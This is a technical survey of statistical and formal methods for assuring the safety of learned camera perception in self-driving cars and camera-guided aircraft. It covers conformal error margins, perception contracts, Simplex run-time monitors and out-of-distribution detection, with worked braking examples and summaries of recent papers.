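One way to adapt the margin to each image is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, divide each error by the network's estimate of how large it should be, use these ratios to calibrate a multiplier, and apply it to the network's estimate for each new box. A blurred, distant pedestrian then gets a larger margin than a clear one. On KITTI, a set of driving images, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones from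 75 to 80 percent. Coverage fell from 75 to 72 percent but stayed above the target of 60. The guarantee is still marginal, however, and if the network underestimates its uncertainty in fog, the margins there will be too small.

Engineers can get a guarantee for each of a few broad conditions by calibrating separately on each. *KEPT* (2026) does this for ground robots that navigate in fog. A single margin for the whole route was too small in thick fog, and in clear air it was so large that it closed off passages the robot could have used. The method therefore calibrates one margin for each level of visibility and selects among them by viewing direction.

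Each condition needs its own calibration set. Coverage of 99 percent in fog requires at least 99 foggy images, and coverage of 99.9999 percent (α = 10⁻⁶) requires at least 999,999. If engineers collected images at random and 1 percent of them were foggy, they would need about 100 million images in total to reach the higher level.

### Calibrating by weather

Taylor and colleagues used risk control to set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather. They allowed the detector to miss 20 percent of the objects in an image on average, which is very high for a safety function. Their first data set, DAWN, has 889 usable photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand.

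With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each condition, the miss rate was between 18.8 and 19.4 percent in all four, and the detector raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image.

Night driving was much harder. On a larger American data set, BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20 percent, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not drive normally if it braked for each of them, so the guarantee on misses is of little use here without a better detector. The detector drew no box around 11 to 18 percent of objects, even at the lowest confidence score, so no threshold could have met a stricter limit,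 such as 5 percent.

The car must also detect the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera image but could not reliably identify fog. A separate visibility sensor might solve this, or the car could always use the lowest threshold and accept the false alarms. The guarantee also holds only if future fog resembles the 256 foggy photographs in the collection. If all of those photographs show daytime, it does not cover fog at night.

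They propose letting engineers set the trade-off directly. If avoiding one missed object is worth λ false alarms, the best rule is to keep every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 10, that is 9.1 percent. They fitted the probability estimate on BDD100K, using the detector's internal outputs. But in fog, on the other data set, about 17 percent of the boxes near this cut-off contained real objects, so the estimate was too low and the rule would discard some boxes it should keep. The rule has no guarantee on missed objects yet, but they plan to add one by calibrating λ.

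### When use differs from calibration

A mismatch between the training images and the calibration images does not reduce coverage. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K and used it on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Coverage stayed above its target because they also calibrated on CODA. The detector was less accurate there, and the margins compensated for a smaller share of its badly placed boxes. The guarantee weakens when the calibration images differ from those the vehicle encounters in use.

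Let P be the distribution of the calibration images, Q the distribution in use, and d the *total variation distance* between them, the same measure that limited how far a simulated failure rate could be from the real one. The probability that the margin is large enough can change by at most d, so

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d.

If d is 0.05, a guarantee of 0.99 becomes 0.94. The fog example shows that coverage can fall this far. If the share of foggy frames rises from 1 to 6 percent and nothing else changes, d is 0.05, and the coverage of a margin that fails in every foggy frame and no others drops from 99 to 94 percent. The permitted error rate has grown sixfold. For α = 10⁻⁶, the same d would increase it by a factor of about 50,000, so a very strict guarantee depends almost entirely on d.

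Nobody can measure d for camera images, because there are far too many possible images to compare their probabilities. The bound may also be too pessimistic. If a new camera stamps the date in a corner of every frame, d is 1 and the bound is useless, though the network may work exactly as before. The error margins still hold if the distribution of the scores hasn't changed, and engineers can estimate whether it has from a sample of labelled images taken in the new conditions. If they have enough of those images, they can recalibrate instead.

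### Weighting the calibration images

When labelled images from the new conditions are scarce, engineers can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises the method. Each calibration image x gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the calibration set, and engineers compute the error margin from the weighted scores.

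Suppose fog makes up 1 percent of 1,000 calibration images but 20 percent of the frames in use. Each of the ten foggy images then gets a weight of 20 and each of the others about 0.81, so the result depends heavily on the foggy ones. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 1,000 weighted images give about as much information as 215 equally weighted ones.

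The full method also reserves weight for the new frame, whose error might exceed any seen so far. For a foggy frame the reserve is 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. That is more than the allowed error rate of 1 percent, so the method gives no finite margin in fog. Engineers would need about 2,000 calibration images in the same proportions to get a finite margin.

Weighting assumes that the mix of images has changed but the correct answer for any given image has not. This is plausible for pedestrians, as long as labellers keep to the same rules. Weighting also assumes that every condition in use occurs in the calibration set. It can't correct for fog, for example, if no calibration image contains fog. The guarantee also requires the exact ratio w(x), which engineers have to estimate.

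*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from how densely the old and new examples cluster around each point, and caps extreme weights. The researchers used recorded movements of ships and a robot arm, not images. Weighted and ordinary calibration gave nearly the same results, apparently because the researchers had already adapted their classifier to the new conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well estimated weights handle a large change.

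A variant for conditions that change gradually gives more weight to recent scores. This suits a fleet whose cameras age, but someone has to keep labelling new images.

### Widening the margin

Robust conformal prediction instead makes the margin large enough for every distribution within a stated distance of the old one. The size of the increase depends on how engineers describe the change. If they believe that no error will grow by more than 3 pixels, they add 3 pixels to the margin. If they believe only that d is at most 0.05, they can keep 90 percent coverage by calibrating for 95 percent. No finite margin can guarantee 99 percent coverage in that case, because 5 percent of frames in the new conditions might have errors of any size.

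Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to predict the paths of two others and avoid them (*When Environments Shift*, 2026). The researchers created ten conditions in which the other vehicles' speeds and destinations differed from those in the original calibration data. The vehicle observed how fast the other two were moving sideways, and a generative model trained on five of the ten conditions produced artificial prediction errors to match those speeds. The researchers calibrated the error margins on these artificial errors, then widened the margins to allow for the generative model's inaccuracy.

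Two versions with widened margins met the 90 percent coverage target in all ten conditions. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, margins from the original data often led to safety violations. Unwidened margins from the artificial errors often did too, though less predictably. Generating enough artificial errors took up to half a second per planning step, while the simulated vehicles moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle would need a faster version. The simulation supplied the other vehicles' exact positions, so the test did not involve a camera.

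The method needs an observable quantity that tracks the change, such as traffic density or visibility, and a limit on how much the errors can differ from the model's. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that limit from a few recordings of the new condition or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions on record. For slightly denser traffic, the most similar recordings are probably a good guide. For a kind of glare that no one has recorded, the most similar condition may be ordinary sunshine, and the margin would then be too small.

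## From perception error to the behaviour of the whole system

Whether an error margin is too small depends on how the vehicle uses it. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a pedestrian standing in the road. The car can brake at 6 m/s², and its brakes take hold half a second after the pedestrian comes within the distance at which it should react. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop.

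If the perception component can overestimate distances by up to 10 percent, a pedestrian 26.25 metres away may appear to be 28.9 metres away. The car therefore has to start braking at an estimated 28.9 metres. At ten frames a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres during each missed frame. If it starts braking one frame too late, it hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 6 × 1.5) ≈ 4.2 m/s, or 15 km/h, and if it starts five frames too late, at 34 km/h.

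Engineers can allow for k missed frames in a row by making the car brake at an estimated distance of 1.1 × (26.25 + 1.5k) metres. For k = 1 that is 30.6 metres, and the car then stops in time even if its detector misses every other frame, so safety doesn't require high accuracy per frame. High accuracy isn't enough for safety either, because a detector with a miss rate of only 1 percent may still miss one pedestrian in every frame. The car then hits that pedestrian without braking, whatever braking distance the engineers choose.

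### Why miss rates don't multiply

A detector's misses come in runs, so its overall miss rate is not enough to calculate the probability that it misses several frames in a row. If a detector misses 10 percent of frames and the misses are independent, it misses six in a row with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Suppose instead that 1 percent of pedestrians are hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 90 percent of frames. It misses everyone else in 9.2 percent of frames, so the overall miss rate is still 10 percent. The table compares the probability of braking too late in the two cases.

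| Missed frames allowed for | Estimated distance at which the car brakes | Too late, if misses are independent | Too late, if some pedestrians are hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 m | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30.6 m | 1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 37.2 m | 0.0001% | 0.53% |
| 20 | 61.9 m | 10⁻¹⁹% | 0.11% |

A few extra metres solve the problem if misses are independent. For the hard-to-detect pedestrians, however, allowing for 20 missed frames instead of five cuts the risk only to about a fifth of what it was, and it makes the car brake for people who still have four seconds to leave the road.

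### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a bound on perception error that is enough to prove the whole system safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it using a set R of safe states that the vehicle should never leave. For the car, R could contain every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. Let h(x, e) be the estimate that perception produces when the true state is x and the conditions, such as weather and light, are e. The controller g turns an estimate into a command, and f(x, u) is the next state after command u. A contract M gives a set of permitted estimates M(x) for each true state x, and it must satisfy two conditions:

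- *Conformance*: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in the stated conditions.
- *Correctness*: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

If both hold and the car starts in R, it is still in R after one step, and therefore after every later step. In the braking example, M might permit any estimate up to 1.1 times the true distance. Correctness then follows from the arithmetic above, as long as the brakes perform as assumed. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 35.6 metres to stop, and the same contract no longer guarantees that it will stop before reaching the pedestrian. Arithmetic can't establish conformance, because conformance depends on cameras, pedestrians and weather.

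Missed frames complicate the contract. If M permits "nothing there" as an estimate, the car may miss its last chance to brake, and correctness fails. Engineers can solve this by adding the number of consecutive missed frames to the state x. The contract can then permit, say, up to five misses in a row but not six.

A 10 percent limit at every distance is also stricter than the car needs. If the pedestrian is 80 metres away, an estimate of 200 metres does no harm, because the car has no reason to brake yet. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, say that a single error limit works when conditions hardly change but becomes too restrictive as they vary more. More flexible contracts use logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks to set a different limit for each state.

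The verifiers that bound a network's output over a set of images can't check conformance, because conformance concerns the true state behind an image and not its pixels. Researchers instead collect pairs of true and estimated states from simulators or specially instrumented vehicles. In some of the work that Mitra and colleagues review, an optimisation program then searches for a contract that satisfies correctness and fits as much of the data as possible. The proof therefore always succeeds, and any weakness in perception appears as data that violate the contract.

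Contracts can also help engineers find a safe operational design domain. The engineers try to construct a contract for a wide range of conditions and, if they fail, narrow the range and try again. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses this kind of method for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Earlier work had kept a vehicle in a straight lane. That vehicle's state takes 3 numbers to describe, whereas these two systems need 6 and 12. The analysis produced ranges of conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and it identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure.

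Such a range can guarantee only as much as the data behind it support. If 3,000 independent test frames contain no violation, the zero-failure bound still allows a violation rate of one in 1,000 frames, or one every 100 seconds at ten frames a second.

### Barrier functions

A perception contract checks a controller that engineers have already designed. A *control barrier function* limits what the controller may do at each moment. For the car, we can use its spare distance, which is the distance d to the pedestrian minus the distance needed for braking at speed v:

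B = d − v²/12.

This leaves out the half-second delay. The car can stop in time as long as B is not negative. To keep it that way, the controller must choose its braking so that

dB/dt ≥ −γB,

where γ is a positive constant. The smaller the spare distance, the more slowly it may shrink, so it can approach zero but never fall below it. With γ = 1 per second, the condition works out as braking at no less than 6(1 − B/v) m/s². At 15 m/s and 30 metres from the pedestrian, B is 11.25 metres and the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more.

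This calculation assumes that the distance estimate is exact. A *measurement-robust* barrier function, which Miao and colleagues mention among earlier methods, allows for error in the estimate. If a pedestrian at an estimated 30 metres may be only 27.3 metres away, B may be as low as 8.5 metres, so the car must brake at 2.6 m/s² instead of 1.5.

The car brakes more gradually than with a fixed trigger, but the guarantee still holds only if the error bound is correct at every moment. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the controller has no distance to put into the formula.

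### Putting an image generator in the loop

Instead of assuming an error bound, engineers can try to derive the errors from a model of the camera. Serrano and colleagues joined an image generator to a perception network to check single estimates. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a generator to analyse a whole journey. They studied a small Cessna aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, with a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the steering angle is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In each time step Δt, the true position and heading change as follows:

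p ← p + vΔt sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. The analysis has four steps:

1. Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway. It produces an image from p, θ and two further numbers that stand for other variation, such as where the painted dashes fall.
2. They trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, so that a verifier could handle it, and joined it to the perception network.
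3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
4. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, provided it points roughly straight ahead. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

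This analysis allows for the worst generated image at every step, so it remains valid even if the network makes the same mistake in every frame. That is a major advantage over multiplying error rates. However, Katz and colleagues had to simplify the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were in colour and 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 values), while the analysed ones were grey and 8 by 16 pixels (128 values).

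This proof, like those of Serrano and colleagues, covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly different angle in the two images. This is good evidence that the generator reproduces its training data, but those data came from one stretch of runway in a simulator. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

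### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling images altogether. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that also estimates an aircraft's position and heading during taxiing. It has 24 layers and takes full colour images. They sorted the headings into three categories and the positions into five, ran the network on 11,108 images, and counted how often it confused one category with another. For heading, the results were:

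| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, does the same for position, and applies the controller's command. This makes the model a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

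In the published model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns it right with a probability of 0.27, mostly because the network estimates that it is pointing left. From there, the controller wrongly turns it right again with a probability of 0.037, which takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of passing 35 degrees after two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 percent. But each turn in the model moves the aircraft by a whole category, so this figure reflects the coarseness of the model as well as the inaccuracy of the network.

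The percentages are estimates. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the zero-failure bound still allows this error at a rate of up to about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities to account for limited data, but left out any confusion that never occurred in the data. Calculating the intervals was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

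The model treats each estimate as a new random draw, so correlated misses are a problem here too. The problem is clearest in a version where the system checks the network's internal values for each image, takes another image if the check fails, and gives up after ten failures in a row. About 17.9 percent of images fail, so the model's probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But a second photograph from the same spot in the same light would probably fail too, so the real system might give up far more often.

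TaxiNet estimated the heading category correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). If half of all journeys take place in the dark, pooling the images gives an error rate of 27.4 percent and a 0.16 percent probability of five errors in a row. Calculating that probability separately for bright and dark journeys and then averaging the two results gives 1.04 percent, almost seven times as high.

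Watson and colleagues therefore make a separate table for each condition and analyse a journey as a sequence of *scenarios*, such as 20 steps in bright light followed by ten in the dark. They also derive rules for bounding the probability of an accident when the order of the conditions is not known in advance. This accounts for errors that persist because of the light, provided that an expert has listed light as a condition. Within each scenario, the model still draws each error independently, so a long smear on the taxiway that misleads the network for several seconds would violate this independence assumption.

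### Checking the model in a new environment

A table measured at one airport may be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* combines the proof with a test of whether its assumptions still hold. The method uses a confidence interval for each confusion instead of a single probability. The software calculates the probability of success using the values within these intervals that make failure most likely, which gives a lower limit. Engineers then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. The result combines this confidence with the lower limit, as in "we are 70 percent confident that the system succeeds with a probability of at least 0.69".

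The first experiment was a simulation without images, in which a vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The researchers collected 200 noisy estimates of the target's position in each of 576 squares. For ten starting points, the lower limit on the probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84. These limits were very cautious, since the vehicle succeeded in every test under unchanged conditions. The limit also depended heavily on the size of the squares. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the squares raised it from 0.036 to 0.9998.

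In four tests under the original conditions, the confidence that the intervals still applied was between 65 and 78 percent. It fell to zero in ten environments where the position estimates were biased and the vehicle succeeded between 2.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. The test clearly separated these two groups, but the researchers left out environments with a smaller bias, where engineers would most need the test, because they could not label those environments conclusively.

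Another weakness is that each confidence figure is a median over all squares, so the confidence is at or below that figure in half of them, and the vehicle may have to cross those squares. The researchers preferred the median to the minimum, which often comes from a square with very little data. The median is more stable, but a proof about the whole journey needs correct intervals wherever the vehicle might go.

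A second experiment did use images, in a standard simulation in which a car must climb out of a valley. The lower limit on success was 0.9991 from the two starting points the researchers report. In both, the car was already close to the top and near its maximum speed.

### Correcting estimates while driving

A perception contract gives the permitted estimates for each true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract by finding all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. The car that brakes at an estimated 28.9 metres does the same, since it allows for a true distance of only 26.25 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a related method, which learns from data how large the error in each estimate could be.

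Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car never leaves R if perception conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. They tested the method in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real detection networks. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane.

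The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe and increased the driving time by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the true state at some point fell outside the set the method had calculated, so the proof did not apply. Miao and colleagues had learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, and on new test data the sets contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time.

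The results also varied with the controller. All three controllers used the same detection networks and correction, but one failed in nine of the 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in three, and the third, which used the simplest steering rule, in none. The third controller evidently tolerated perception errors that made the other two fail. Measuring the detection networks alone could not have revealed this difference.

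### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of argument to AI systems in general. Each system would come with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on perception error, and the specification is that the car doesn't hit anyone.

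Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that could do great harm, because testers can miss a rare failure that an adversary later finds. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety and err on the side of caution where possible.

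Critics object that most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He uses driverless cars as a test case because they already rely on machine learning, lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily in their safety. Even so, none comes with a proof that it won't crash. He also cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

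Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but says that a proof based on a world model has "just moved" the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

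Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only guarantees a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. They also suggest proving safety only for short periods and monitoring the system, so that a simpler backup can take over if reality departs from the model. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that those in a world model are at least explicit, so others can check them.

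The defenders have a good case when it comes to the car's motion. Engineers can assume the worst braking that a maintained car should ever show on a wet road, and the proof then also covers any better braking. Perception has no such obvious worst case. A model that allows for everything a detector might do has to include never detecting the pedestrian, and then no controller that relies on that detector can guarantee safety at 54 km/h. Engineers have to exclude long runs of misses to prove anything useful, and only data can justify doing so.

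Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof moves the problem, but that can still help, because nobody can write down which of the possible images contain a pedestrian. Engineers can measure how often a detector overestimates a distance by more than 10 percent or misses more than five frames in a row. If the contract holds throughout 99.9 percent of encounters with pedestrians, and the car's motion matches the model, the car stops in time in at least 99.9 percent of them. The true figure may be higher, since not every violation ends in a collision, but the proof can't establish that. To show with 95 percent confidence that violations occur in fewer than one encounter in 10 million, engineers would need 30 million independent encounters without a violation.

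## Monitors, redundancy and fallback

Collecting 30 million independent encounters with pedestrians is rarely practical. A manufacturer can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a second function that takes over when something looks unsafe. If engineers can fully verify this function, the safety case can depend on it instead of on the network.

### The Simplex pattern

In the *Simplex* design, which control engineers proposed in 1998, a high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes over when the machine nears the edge of its safe states. The standards organisation ASTM adapted the idea for aircraft in F3269. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, offers this *run-time assurance* as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complicated function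 is safe.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes an architecture in which an input manager checks incoming data and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits. If the aircraft crosses a trigger threshold, a switch hands control from the complicated function to a recovery function. These parts must meet the integrity level that the complicated function's task requires, but the complicated function itself need not. Every condition in which it operates also requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must supply it or forbid operation in that condition.

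ASTM also intends the standard to let manufacturers upgrade the complicated function with few changes to the approval, which would help a company that retrains its network every month. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard's first edition to learned components. Under this approach, a network may still behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture stops this from affecting safety, which requires a monitor that can recognise the unexpected behaviour.

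### Why perception is hard to guard

Some monitors can easily work without the learned network. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation can determine where the drone is, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back, both without relying on the network.

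In a car that brakes for pedestrians, a monitor can use ordinary physics to check each planned movement against the network's list of nearby objects. But if the network has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't on the list, and the monitor can approve a movement that will kill them. The monitor therefore needs its own way of detecting objects, and it has to be more trustworthy than the network's.

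Such a view is easier to get if the monitor only has to detect obstacles, as Salay and Czarnecki suggested. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Perception Simplex*. They reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigations. In three, the system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path, and in the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying her.

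The monitor uses a conventional lidar program that examines one vertical column of points at a time. It calculates the slope from each point to the next and reports an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two beams hit an upright surface on flat ground, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. The program therefore can't miss the surface, and no comparable proof exists for a neural detector.

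The proof has conditions that an engineer can check:

- Every beam must return from the first solid thing it hits, which excludes very absorbent or transparent surfaces and deliberate lidar attacks.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. For one roof-mounted lidar, the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which for the same lidar means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.

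Bansal and colleagues estimate, from typical values for how air absorbs laser light, that haze reduces the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres would become 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in fog. With the brakes assumed earlier (6 m/s² after a delay of half a second), the car could then drive no faster than about 25 km/h in haze and 4.5 km/h in fog. The guarantee still holds, but the car is hardly usable in fog. The program also can't tell a child from an empty cardboard box, so the car has to brake for both.

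### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check for evidence that the network's output is unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but hardly appears in the training images. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign despite plenty of examples. A monitor that checks the operating domain can catch only the Chinese sign. One that compares images with the training data might also catch the rare sign, but it will not catch the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images.

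The simplest way to detect an exit from the domain is to measure its listed conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They feed measurements of light, fog, rain and speed into a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities), which estimates how reliable the object detector is at that moment. They also use simulated drives to refine the domain's limits automatically, but a person needs to check the published rules, because a car doing 60 km/h in poor light and light rain can match one rule that puts it inside the domain and another that puts it outside. Better measurements reduce the share of exits that go unnoticed (u in the exit-risk formula), but only for conditions on the list.

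To catch conditions that nobody listed, engineers can train a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any training method can be relied on to produce a good one. Let D_in be the distribution of familiar images and D_out that of unfamiliar ones. In service, images come from the mixture

(1 − π)D_in + πD_out,

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar images. All the training images come from D_in. The task is *learnable* if some method gets as close as we like to the best available detector as the number of training images grows, at a rate that holds for every D_in, D_out and π under consideration.

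If D_in and D_out can be anything, no method achieves this. Suppose a dim shape in fog could come from either distribution. The best decision depends on which source is more common in service, which the training images don't show. The same training images could therefore come from two situations that require opposite decisions, and any detector trained on them will be wrong in one of those situations.

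Detecting unfamiliar images may not be learnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. Every training set has gaps, and a gap may contain unfamiliar images or familiar ones that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues prove that the task is not learnable for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, it is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help.

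Their theory does allow detection to succeed in narrower settings, such as when there are only finitely many candidates for D_in and these satisfy a further compatibility condition, or when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to a measure that doesn't depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold, so adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

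Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they show that detection is learnable if unfamiliar data always lie more than a fixed distance from familiar data, or if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly. But unless there is also a limit on how widely the familiar data spread, no fixed number of training examples is enough for every case, so engineers can't know in advance how many to collect.

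These theorems allow a detector to work well on a particular kind of novelty, such as a cow on a runway, which probably looks very different from anything in the training images. But a pedestrian carrying a mattress may look much like other pedestrians and still cause the network to make an error, and no theorem guarantees that a monitor will flag the error.

### Checking runway corners against geometry

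A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained one on 10,093 images to find the four corners of a runway and predict its typical error for each. On 1,261 validation images, the predicted errors matched the real ones fairly well, though they were slightly too small. On unfamiliar images, however, such a network can make large errors while predicting small ones, so the researchers added a check based on the known shape of the runway.

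They took it from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares signals from more satellites than it needs and looks for disagreement. Four corners give eight measured coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. That leaves two numbers' worth of information for checking. The software finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures the remaining disagreement. It divides each difference by the predicted error and adds up the squares. If no position fits, the sum is large and the system rejects the image. (The paper's pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round, but its text describes the test correctly.)

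To test the check, Valentin and colleagues artificially moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. A plot shows these cases clearly separated from the normal ones, but the paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold. The test also covers only one kind of error, which was large.

In theory, if the predicted errors are right, the sum exceeds a threshold T in a fraction e^(−T/2) of normal images. At 30 images a second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 images, so limiting false alarms to one per thousand approaches requires a T of 2 ln(3,600,000), or about 30. If the real errors are 20 percent larger than predicted, the rate rises to about one false alarm in ten approaches. An underestimate of that size is realistic, since Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their network's predicted errors by about 20 percent.

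The check also misses one kind of error at any threshold. If the network shifts all four corners just as a real movement of the aircraft would, some position fits them perfectly and the sum is zero. This could happen if the network locked on to a parallel runway of the same size. The corners alone can't reveal the mistake, though satellite navigation might.

### Inspecting internal features

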